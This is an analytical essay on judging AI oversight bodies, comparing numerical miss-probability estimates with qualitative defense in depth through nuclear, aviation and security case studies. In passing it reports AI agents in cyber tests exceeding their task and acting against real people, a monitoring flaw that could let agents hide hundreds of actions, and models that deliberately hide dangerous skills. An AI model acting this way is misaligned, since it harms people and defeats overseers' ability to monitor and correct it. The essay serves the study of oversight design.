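# Numerical Risk Estimates and Qualitative Defense in Depth as Ways to Judge AI Oversight

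## Two ways to judge a set of oversight bodies

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before one of them releases a model, several organizations may search it for serious dangers, such as the ability to run cyberattacks or a tendency to work against its operators. An oversight body is an organization that checks a developer or its systems and can raise an alarm or stop an activity. When several bodies are responsible for catching the same danger, each is one layer of protection. An assessor can judge the layers numerically, by estimating the probability that all of them miss the danger. The assessor can also judge them qualitatively, by asking whether there are enough layers, whether they work independently, and whether they differ in kind. Both methods come from engineering, and nuclear regulators have used both for decades.

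Suppose that three bodies examine a new model before release. The developer's own staff go first, with automated tests, expert reviews and red-teaming, in which researchers try to trick the model past its safeguards. In November 2026, companies still did much of the industry's safety testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, goes next. Last, a government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, runs its own tests. In December 2026, AISI published results for two OpenAI models that had broken through a simulated company network, a test it had spent five months building. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's warning that readers should take the findings as "a floor,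 not a ceiling", since even a properly run test can miss some of what a model can do.

### A miss probability for three bodies

Suppose the model contains a serious danger, and each of the three bodies has a 10% chance of failing to detect it, called its miss probability (the figure is invented). If the misses are independent, the chance that all three bodies miss the danger is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

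Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do the same arithmetic for techniques that make AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent. If each fails exactly when the others do, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing. The general rule covers both extremes and everything between them:

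P(all miss) = P(review misses) × P(evaluator misses, given that the review missed) × P(institute misses, given that both missed)

The two conditional probabilities carry most of the difficulty, because a body's overall record does not reveal them.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) puts this calculation into a longer chain of events. In its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* traces these questions to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk as the whole set of answers, R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}, where each triplet contains a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence.

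In a two-step chain, for example, a reactor loses its outside power supply and then all its emergency diesel generators fail. Analysts estimate how often the first event happens and multiply that by the probability of the second. They do this for every chain they can identify and add up the frequencies of those that end in the same damage. To find the chains, they draw an event tree. As the NRC's *Event tree* defines it, the tree branches according to whether each safety system works or fails, until every path ends in safe recovery or core damage. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first full-scope use of the method.

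For the three bodies, the first step is that a model with the danger comes up for review (say, one model in 20), and the second is that all three miss the danger. The internal review misses 10% of dangers in every row below.

| Assumption | Evaluator misses what the review missed | Institute misses what both missed | All three miss | Releases that carry the danger undetected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
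| Independent bodies | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Independent, but the institute never gets the model | 10% | 100% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Partly the same blind spots | 50% | 80% | 4% | 1 in 500 |
| Identical blind spots | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 in 200 |

The bodies in the first and third rows can have the same individual records, with each missing 10% of dangers overall. But in the third row they tend to miss the same dangers, which makes the result 40 times worse. A PRA should therefore give a range, probably a wide one. The NRC writes that PRA results "can't be reduced to a single number."

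### Shared causes, redundancy and diversity

Engineers call the problem in the third row common-cause failure. The NRC's glossary of risk terms defines it as the failure of two or more components from a shared cause, with diesel generators as the example. Bad fuel oil keeps both generators from starting. A plugged radiator may keep one from starting and make the other quit while running, so one cause can produce two faults that look unrelated. Similarly, an evaluator and an institute that worked from the same incomplete training records might publish very different reports and still miss the danger for the same reason.

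The glossary also describes a layer that adds no protection. When the reactor has lost outside power and its generators, the electric cooling pumps stop even if nothing is wrong with them. An analyst who multiplied in a separate probability of pump failure would therefore underestimate the chance of the accident. Similarly, a reviewer who only rereads the developer's test results adds no protection if those results are wrong.

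The NRC concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of reactor safety systems, because they can defeat redundancy. Reliability engineers use the term "beta factor" for the share of a layer's failures that comes from shared causes.

Redundancy means having more than one layer for the same job. Diversity means that the layers differ in ways that make a shared failure less likely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* explains the difference with a person who must not oversleep. Several clock radios are redundant, but one power cut would stop them all. A wind-up clock and a battery-powered phone add diversity because they would still work. But diversity protects only against particular causes of failure, and none of these alarms would wake an owner who set them all for 7 pm instead of 7 am.

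Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *diversity* (2014) to include either physically different systems or similar systems that reach the objective in different ways. Its entry for *diverse redundancy* (2015) covers different designs or resources that perform the same function. Three oversight bodies that run the same set of test questions are redundant. If one of them examines training data instead, and another tries to defeat the developer's monitoring, the set is more diverse, even if all three are private companies in the same city.

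Oversight bodies that are separate on an organization chart can still share a weakness. AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as one of several across the sector. OpenAI's agents had breached the AI company Hugging Face that same summer. AISI notes that the circumstances differed, but a government institute and a private developer, with different owners and duties, had both run tests in which agents did things nobody had intended. For a time, the government layer provided less oversight than its existence on paper suggested, though AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations by October 1.

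### The same three bodies without a number

Defense in depth is the practice of requiring several successive layers so that safety does not rest on any one of them. The idea is older than PRA. The NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* cites a 1957 report that called for "multiple lines of defense" against reactor accidents. There is no single agreed wording, and the NRC's glossary lists several definitions that people have used but leaves the formal one to the agency's commissioners. Slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote the international safety principles, under which no single technical, human or organizational failure should be able to cause harm and each level must be effective independently of the others.

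One way to apply the idea is to ask of each layer, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" According to the NRC's history, this reasoning means that a reactor needs a containment building and an emergency plan even if people think they are very unlikely to be used. For the three bodies, an assessor can ask whether each layer exists, whether it could act alone, and what it shares with the others.

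Whether a layer exists is not a trivial question, because an institute that gets access to only some models is a layer for only some releases. An average miss probability would obscure that difference. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get access to new models from the two companies, and noted that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. AISI's December results for OpenAI's models show that the lack of access was not permanent for both companies.

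Whether a body could act alone is a separate matter from whether it can find things. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI in a pilot review from July 21 to August 11, 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of view. As detection, that is a success. The terms were tighter on everything after detection. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report, and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose the redactions, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. A low miss probability would describe their searching well and say nothing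 about their power to warn anyone. (A careful PRA could add a third step to the chain, the probability that a detected danger leads to action. The analyst has to think of it first.)

The government institute also has limits. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI contributes expertise to an industry-wide effort and does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. On this account, AISI can publish a finding, but the developer or some other authority decides what to do next.

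The layers are usually said to share money, access and people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, review studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. They add that only a handful of well-resourced organizations can do rigorous evaluations.

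More access can make evaluators better individually but less independent of one another. OpenAI announced agreements in November 2026 with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, some of the same resources that OpenAI's researchers use. Outsiders who see only a model's answers tend to miss risks, so this access should make each evaluator better at its job. But a gap in OpenAI's records could then become a gap in everyone's work. The four have different tasks. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, while Transluce will look for what OpenAI's own alignment evaluations leave out. An assessor has to judge, without a formula, how much those differences help when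 one company supplies the evidence.

### Four things called numbers

People who argue about "numbers" in risk assessment are often arguing about different objects.

A measured frequency is one count divided by another. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and flagged 47 of them, or 9.8%, as breaching two or more regulatory frameworks at once. The paper concludes from this and the low overlap between frameworks that having several frameworks is not a safety net by default. The count is useful, but it comes from a collection of incidents, so it cannot show how many harms the frameworks prevented. A frequency can also be accurate but measure something other than the risk being judged. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models got about 67% on 600 chemistry questions with both harmless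 and harmful uses, in a test that the company Scale AI built with the US government's AI center. That figure is the share of correct answers, which is different from the probability that somebody makes a weapon.

An elicited probability comes from people's judgment rather than from counting past events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, lists a 40% probability of catastrophic harm from governance failure under business as usual.

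Counting and judging overlap. According to the NRC's glossary, when events are too rare to count, analysts start with a belief and adjust it as evidence comes in, which is called Bayesian updating. Suppose an analyst thinks an evaluator misses 10% of dangers and gives that belief the weight of ten past trials with one miss. The developer then hides 20 known flaws in test models, and the evaluator misses six. The updated estimate is (1 + 6) / (10 + 20), or about 23%. A colleague who started from five misses in ten would get about 37% from the same evidence.

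A relative ranking only puts things in order, so it stays the same if every estimate behind it is ten times too low, though it may change if only some of them are. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry had a long list of possible safety improvements. The NRC's history describes a system that ranked them by factors including how many important accident sequences each improvement would affect and how long it would take.

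An index score adds up points. An assessor might give an evaluator three points for access, two for independent funding and two for expertise, and report seven out of ten. The total depends on the weight given to each criterion, and a body with eight points is not necessarily twice as good as one with four. Ziosi and colleagues grant that quantitative scores may be easier to compare and aggregate, but warn that they can mislead when used inappropriately, because they compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

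So an objection to arbitrary weights does not apply to a count of planted flaws. Evidence that experts are poor at estimating the absolute probability of a failure does not show whether they can rank weak points correctly. Much of the dispute over numerical risk assessment is easier to follow once the reader knows which kind of number the critic means.

### Four tests for both approaches

Accuracy is the first test of any judgment about the three bodies. Nobody will observe enough releases to check a figure of 1 in 20,000 directly, although planted flaws can test parts of it. "The layers are independent" is also a factual claim and can be just as wrong, but the error may take longer to find because the claim doesn't specify how often the layers should fail together.

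Assessors can also disagree under either method. The two analysts above saw the same 20 trials and arrived at 23% and 37%. Two people using the qualitative method could disagree just as badly about OpenAI's evaluators. One might see four layers with different tasks, while the other might see a single layer because all four depend on one company's permission.

A judgment should also improve decisions. The NRC credits PRA with helping plants find and correct subtle vulnerabilities, which it can do even if the final figure is wrong. In the three-body case, though, an assessor with no figures would also notice that the institute had not received the model. If both approaches lead to the same repair, the calculation needs some other benefit to justify it, perhaps showing which of two repairs to fund first.

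Finally, the two methods are equally easy to misuse. A developer that wants a reassuring figure can assume that the bodies fail independently and report 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 500, without saying anything false about any single body. With the qualitative method, the developer can list its internal review, its evaluators and the government institute, call the list defense in depth, and leave out what each may publish.

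## Reliability theory applied to institutions

The calculation that turns three 10% miss probabilities into one in a thousand began as a way to build computers. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to make a dependable machine out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. According to Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), von Neumann's solution was to feed the same information into several identical machines and accept the result that most of them gave. The majority would outvote an occasional wrong answer, so the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts.

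The political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government in 1969. His article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" attacked the belief that giving two agencies the same job wastes money. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a blog post about US weapons purchasing, quotes his main claim that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability." In the three-body example, each added body makes a joint miss ten times less likely. Without duplicates, every part has to be nearly perfect. In the post's example, a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time works only 37% of the time.

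Duplication also exposes mistakes, a benefit that multiplying failure probabilities leaves out. According to Acquisition Talk, the US Defense Department was paying over $400 million per rocket launch on average, and would never have known that a launch could cost under $100 million if SpaceX had not built a competing rocket. Similarly, an outside evaluator can find a danger and reveal that the developer's internal review missed it.

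Landau's result holds only if the agencies do the same job. Suppose the internal review looks only for cyber capabilities, the evaluator only for signs of deception, and the government institute only for help with biological weapons. An organization chart would still show three bodies, but none would back up another. If a model has all three dangers, there is a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one gets past the body responsible for it.

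The agencies also have to fail independently. Jonathan Bendor, who took up Landau's idea in a book on redundancy in government, gave the example of a car with three separate brake circuits. In the passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he multiplies the circuits' failure probabilities, assuming that a fault in one does not impair the others.

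### Shared causes and the beta factor

Strictly, that condition is too weak, because all three circuits can fail without impairing one another if a mechanic fills them with the same contaminated fluid. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes cascading failures, where one fault causes the next, from failures with a common external cause.

Aviation has had both. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean until the plane dropped out of the ash. Downer writes that the industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's redundant hydraulic systems. Redundant parts can also fail together because they share a design. In 1996 the guidance computer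 of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when a number proved too large for it, and its identical backup shut down for the same reason. Even programs that different people write separately can share faults, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a 1986 experiment.

The beta-factor model puts shared causes into the calculation. Let p be each body's miss probability, and let b, the beta factor, be the share of its misses that come from causes common to all the bodies. A shared cause then makes everyone miss the danger with probability bp. Each body's remaining misses have probability (1 − b)p and are independent of the others'. For three bodies:

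P(all miss) = bp + ((1 − b)p)³

With p = 10% and b = 0.1, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.07%, for a total of about 1.1%. That is almost eleven times the figure for fully independent bodies, even though 90% of each body's misses are independent of the others'. The sum counts a few cases twice, but this makes no practical difference at these values.

| Beta factor | Two bodies all miss | Three bodies all miss | Four bodies all miss |
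| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first term of the formula does not depend on the number of bodies, so adding bodies cannot reduce it. A fourth body cuts the miss probability by 90% if the bodies are independent, but by about 6% if b = 0.1.

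Nuclear engineers knew by 1975 that redundancy can improve reliability only up to a limit. In *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, Apostolakis (1975) modeled redundant equipment exposed to "shocks," such as fires or earthquakes, that destroy every component at once. The system can never be more reliable than its protection against those shocks, however many duplicates it has.

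He illustrated this with figures from an earlier calculation for a reactor's protection channels. Each channel fails from its own causes at a rate of 0.1 per year, shared causes disable all the channels at a rate of 0.01 per year, and staff test the channels every tenth of a year. The probability of a shared failure between two tests is 1 in 1,000. The probability that independent faults disable every channel is 1 in 10,000 with two channels, 1 in a million with three and 1 in 100 million with four. A shared failure is therefore 10 times more likely than independent failure of every channel when there are two channels, and 100,000 times more likely when there are four. These rates correspond to a beta factor of only about 0.09 (0.01 out of 0.11).

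Apostolakis wrote that the rate of shared failures would come from "available data, if any, and mainly engineering judgment." Engineers can estimate how often one component fails by looking at similar components elsewhere. Shared failures are harder to estimate this way, because even systems built for the same purpose differ, and a new kind of multiple failure may occur in only one of them. Estimating them for oversight bodies is harder still, because there are far fewer oversight bodies than valves and pumps, and nobody keeps a long record of the dangers that several of them missed together.

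An assessor who refuses to guess b can still bound the chance that all three bodies miss a danger. If each body misses 10% of dangers and nothing is known about how the misses overlap, that chance lies anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is 10% if they all miss the same dangers, but it could be 0 if, out of 100 dangers, the review misses ten, the evaluator a different ten and the institute another ten. This last case would be better than independence, and people who choose bodies for their different methods are hoping for it. However, the assessor can conclude from this range only that three bodies are no worse than one.

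### Missing a danger and stopping something safe

The discussion so far has considered only missed dangers. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's work to cover both type I and type II errors, the two ways a yes-or-no decision can be wrong, and applied the theory to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A space agency can launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. Similarly, an AI oversight body can miss a danger or stop a safe model.

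Suppose that each of the three bodies wrongly objects to 5% of safe models. If they act independently and any one of them can veto a release, together they stop 14% of safe models (1 − 0.95³). Other voting rules divide the errors differently:

| Rule for stopping a release | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One body decides alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three can stop it | 0.1% | 14% |
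| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must object | 27% | 0.01% |

Von Neumann's majority vote does better than a single body in both columns. Requiring all three bodies to object makes missed dangers much more common, although the developer could still truthfully say that three organizations had examined the model.

False alarms considerably change the case for a fourth body. The figures here assume that b = 0.1 for misses, that false objections are independent, that any one body can veto a model and that one model in 20 is dangerous. Adding a fourth body then reduces misses from 1.07% to 1.01% of dangerous models and raises the share of safe models stopped from 14% to nearly 19%. The fourth body wrongly stops about 1,200 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Wrongly stopping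 a model may delay a developer by a few weeks for further testing, while missing a dangerous one could be a catastrophe. But the calculation leaves out how developers respond, and one that has watched its overseers stop hundreds of safe models will probably look for a way around them.

Under all of these rules, somebody must also collect the objections and act on them. Downer describes the same problem in machines. A redundant system needs a mechanism that detects when a part has failed and switches to the backup. Giving that mechanism its own backup would require another mechanism to manage the pair, and so on. He quotes a 1993 report to the US aviation regulator, which said of some of these mechanisms that "they just have to work correctly." If the developer's chief executive decides whether to release a model, three independent warnings can all fail because that one person doesn't act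 on them.

### How many tests a figure needs

Planted flaws can measure an oversight body's miss probability, but supporting a low figure takes many of them. A body that misses 1% of flaws has only a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean record over about 300 trials supports a claim of "below 1%" at 95% confidence. If the body misses one, the same claim requires about 475 trials. A claim of "below 0.1%" requires about 3,000 trials without a miss.

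Checking the joint figure requires all three bodies to search the same test models. Suppose they do this 300 times and at least one of them finds the flaw every time. If the beta factor b were 0.1, we would expect about three flaws to be missed by all three bodies, and the chance of seeing no such misses would be about 4%. The result would be fairly strong evidence against b = 0.1. But if b were 0.05, the same result would occur 17% of the time, and the joint miss probability would still be about six times the figure that assumes independence.

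Human reviewers can't realistically complete 300 trials. METR and Redwood Research's pilot review at OpenAI took three weeks, so 300 reviews of that length would take one team more than 17 years. Automated tests are much faster, but 300 variations of one trick reveal little about how the system handles other tricks. Also, no number of trials can test for flaws that nobody thought to plant. For example, an engineer listing test conditions for jet engines before 1982 would have left out volcanic ash.

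Downer argues that redundancy appealed to engineers partly because it let them claim more reliability than they could demonstrate in a laboratory. If one part fails once in 10,000 trials, multiplying the failure rates implies that two such parts should fail together once in 100 million, and nobody has to run 100 million trials. But the multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently, and one way to check that is to test them together, which requires the trials that the multiplication was supposed to avoid.

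### Whether another layer can make things worse

In the beta-factor formula, an additional body is at worst useless. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that it can do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, people called for more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could make the facilities less secure, and gave three reasons.

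He called the first "common-mode error", meaning that an added component may itself bring down the others. In the extracts that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan uses the example of jet engines and assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy every other engine. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic), the chance of losing the plane is 10% with one engine and 8.2% with two. With three it rises to 11.5%, because each added engine is another that can catch fire and destroy the rest.

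Guards can steal what they are hired to protect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. AI oversight has similar risks. Each evaluator with access to a developer's source code adds another place it could be stolen from. A safety test can also do damage itself, as when agents in AISI's cyber tests acted against real people.

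Sagan's second reason was social shirking, in which people make less effort when they believe others will catch what they miss. This can happen with backup agencies but not with backup pumps, because people in one agency know about the others. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) had already objected that earlier work on redundancy treated agencies' behavior as fixed, and built a model in which agencies choose how hard to work and may have different goals from the politician who employs them.

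Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. Genesis crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the flaw survived partly because there were so many reviewers. But the reviewers could also have worked from the same faulty drawing, and one crash is not enough evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

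Shirking would cancel the benefit of three independent bodies only if it raised each body's miss probability from 10% to about 46%. The three together would then do no better than one diligent body (0.46³ is about 0.1). With a beta factor above zero, the benefit is smaller, so milder shirking would cancel it.

Sagan's third mechanism, overcompensation, is that people take greater risks because they feel protected. His main example is the Challenger launch. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket. The second was a backup in case the first leaked, but cold weather stiffened both. On the night before the launch, four managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, first wanted to postpone because of the cold. According to Sagan, all four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

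Others have explained that night differently. The presidential commission's report stressed the pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed rules and an engineering culture that had come to accept abnormal results. Sagan pointed out, in response to the commission, that the officials knew what cold could do to the rings and had analyzed it that night under the existing safety rules. He also objected that Vaughan's account does not adequately explain why nobody asked for more time. Sagan's own explanation is plausible, but it depends on inferring the managers' reasons from what they later told investigators.

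The same effect can occur in the three-body example. At b = 0.1, three bodies reduce the chance of missing a danger from 10% to 1.1%, a factor of about nine. If the developer responds by attempting riskier models, so that almost one in two contains a serious danger instead of one in 20, the added risk cancels the whole improvement.

### Bunn's reply and a simulation

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, agreed that adding guards is not like adding spare pumps. He added three problems to Sagan's list: a plant that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork its guards, check their backgrounds less carefully or hold down their pay. But in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) pointed out that Sagan had assumed the strength of the effects he described. No public data showed how large they were.

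In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, and in a second version by 0.95. The table shows the results of all three versions, assuming the guards are otherwise independent.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
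| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | more than 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | more than 99% |

With subtraction, a plant should stop at two guards. With a multiplier of 0.85 it should stop at about five, and with 0.95 it can keep adding guards well past ten. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, so their administrators evidently do not believe that guards beyond the fifth are worthless. But this is evidence about what administrators believe, and Sagan's complaint was that they find extra guards too tempting.

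Adding guards could also make each guard more effective. Bunn cites reports that guards at some US plants expected to run away from a serious attack because they were outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. One traitor can be decisive in a force of five but is much less dangerous in a force of 20, and a large force has enough people to ensure that nobody does a critical job alone. To illustrate the possible effect, Bunn drew another curve, in which a lone guard is only 10% effective and each added guard makes the others more effective until there are ten. The force is almost fully effective by the ninth guard.

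His remaining objection applies to the 10% in the three-body example. Guards who would defeat three attackers might lose to ten, so an "effectiveness" of 75% means little until somebody specifies the attack. Nuclear regulators therefore define a design basis threat, which states the number and capabilities of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. An evaluator may miss 10% of the models that display a dangerous skill when asked and 90% of those that deliberately hide it. A miss probability for "dangers" in general averages over such cases in unknown proportions.

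Bunn wanted to collect data from the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already ran, with weapons that work roughly like laser tag. He conceded that the exercises were unrealistic because the defenders knew when a test was under way, which he expected to hide some effects, such as shirking. He recommended that people outside the guard force design the tests, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. He also described a widely used program that simulates attacks on nuclear sites. It did not explicitly model anything that makes guards less effective in larger groups, so it predictably showed that more guards are better.

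Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a simulation that did include Sagan's mechanisms, and it supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. An earlier conference version explains how one mechanism, common-mode error, works in the model. Two facilities need ten guards and have eight. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire until security seems adequate, but they can still supervise only ten guards. As the number of guards grows past ten, infiltration becomes more likely and the terrorists become stronger. Security rises for a while, then falls before it reaches the target, and the managers respond by hiring more guards. Common-mode error was the only mechanism that made the system backfire by itself.

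Shirking alone made the guard force inefficient, and it made the common-mode problem worse. The hypothesis that overcompensation would cause a backfire failed, but overcompensation did lead the managers to keep adding facilities until security was only just adequate, which made the system easy to upset. Security was much better when the managers expanded their capacity for supervision along with the guard force. For AI oversight, this would mean that the capacity to coordinate evaluators has to grow with the number of evaluators.

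But the simulation used no data on real guards, and its inputs largely determine its results. Each guard's effectiveness drops to 70% when the force is 1.2 times its normal size, to 60% at 1.5 times, and to 55% at double the size, where it stays. If the normal force is ten, 12 guards do the work of only 8.4, and it takes about 17 to match the original ten. A manager who could afford only 12 guards would conclude that adding guards had backfired because of shirking. The model's managers have a larger budget and keep hiring until the problem goes away. Ghaffarzadegan notes that other versions of the curve lead to the same overall behavior as long as effectiveness levels off above zero, which it does not do in Sagan's subtractive version.

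In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a Stanford event, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made both men realize how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

### A design review on an oil platform

The best case for estimating organizational risk numerically comes from offshore engineering. In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, published in *Science* in 1990, the Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell argued that organizational errors often lie behind the failure of critical systems, but that engineers look for technical remedies, partly because of how they analyze risks and failures. Their models relate a system's safety to its components and operators but leave out the people who check the drawings, so engineers can't use them to tell whether better checking would make the system safer.

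Her method adds an organizational level to an ordinary PRA. The analyst starts with the probability that the platform fails if particular components fail, then estimates how features of the organization affect the probability that those components fail. This requires figures for how often organizational errors occur and how much they weaken the system. Improving the organization changes these figures, and the analyst uses the new figures to recalculate the probability that the platform fails.

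Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of platform designs contain a serious error, that the design review misses 30% of those errors, and that an uncorrected error adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the platform fails during its lifetime. Missed errors then add 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, to the average platform's risk of failure. A review that missed only 15% of the errors would halve that amount.

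Paté-Cornell applied the method to jacket-type platforms, which stand on the seabed on a steel frame. She found that a better design review could make them substantially more reliable, at about one hundredth of the cost of getting the same result with more steel. The finding is relevant to AI oversight because a design review closely resembles what an oversight body does. In both, people who did not produce the work check it for serious mistakes before anyone relies on it.

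She described estimates of this kind as "coarse," and the number behind the recommendation came from a model. Nobody had compared failure rates between platforms built with and without the stronger review, a comparison that would take decades because platforms rarely fail. Analysts also have to rely heavily on expert judgment to estimate the rate of organizational errors and the share that a review catches, because both are hard to observe.

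The recommendation can still be right, however, even if the estimates behind it are far off. Suppose that in the invented example the better review actually misses 27% of errors instead of 15%. Its benefit is a fifth of what the analyst expected, but if steel costs a hundred times as much as review for the expected benefit, review is still about 20 times cheaper for the same benefit. Steel would become the better choice only if the analyst had overestimated review's benefit by a factor of more than 100. A company could reasonably act on that comparison even with little idea of how often its platforms will fail.

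Paté-Cornell later used the same framework to study the 1988 fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* works backward from the accident to the decisions that contributed to it, and then to the organizational causes of those decisions, such as flawed design guidelines and a poor balance between production and safety. It shows that the framework can describe a real disaster, but it is weak evidence that the framework's probabilities are accurate, because tracing a known chain of events is much easier than assigning probabilities to all the possible chains beforehand.

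### Which assumption drives the answer

The three-body calculation allows the same kind of comparison. With three bodies, a 10% miss probability for each and a beta factor of 0.1, the chance that all of them miss the same problem is 1.07%. Adding a fourth body lowers it to 1.01%. Halving the share of misses that come from shared causes instead, perhaps by giving one evaluator its own source of evidence, lowers it to 0.59%. Halving every body's miss probability instead lowers it to 0.51%.

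Under the formula, halving b does more good than adding a fourth body if b is above about 0.02, and less good if b is below that. An assessor can therefore choose between these two improvements without an exact beta factor, by judging whether shared causes account for more than about one miss in fifty. They almost certainly do for evaluators that rely on one developer for their access and records.

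If the developer halves the share of its models that contain the danger, it halves the number of dangerous releases at every value of b, however much the overseers' mistakes overlap. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a system-safety paper from MIT, argues more generally that the most effective measures eliminate a hazard or make it much less likely by means other than redundancy, such as replacing a hazardous material or removing unnecessary complexity.

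The formula does not supply a value for b. If b is 0.1, about one dangerous model in 93 gets past all three bodies, and if b is 0.5, about one in 20 does. A regulator might accept the first rate and reject the second. Two assessors could agree on every measured miss rate and still disagree about whether b is 0.1 or 0.5 for these bodies, and resolving that would take hundreds of joint trials.

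## The Reactor Safety Study and the misuse of its figures

An uncertain estimate of joint failure can do harm when people repeat it without mentioning the uncertainty. This happened with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400).

The study had a political purpose from the start. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident, and Congress would have to decide whether to extend it. In August 1972 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, told Congress that the agency had begun the study to help it make recommendations about the act. This history appears in a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), as chairman of the NRC, sent to three congressional subcommittees.

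According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), a government laboratory calculated in 1957 that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update, and when Senator Mike Gravel asked for a copy, the agency refused but promised him a new study.

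Experts could only guess how likely such an accident was, and their guesses differed widely. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. AEC staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities."

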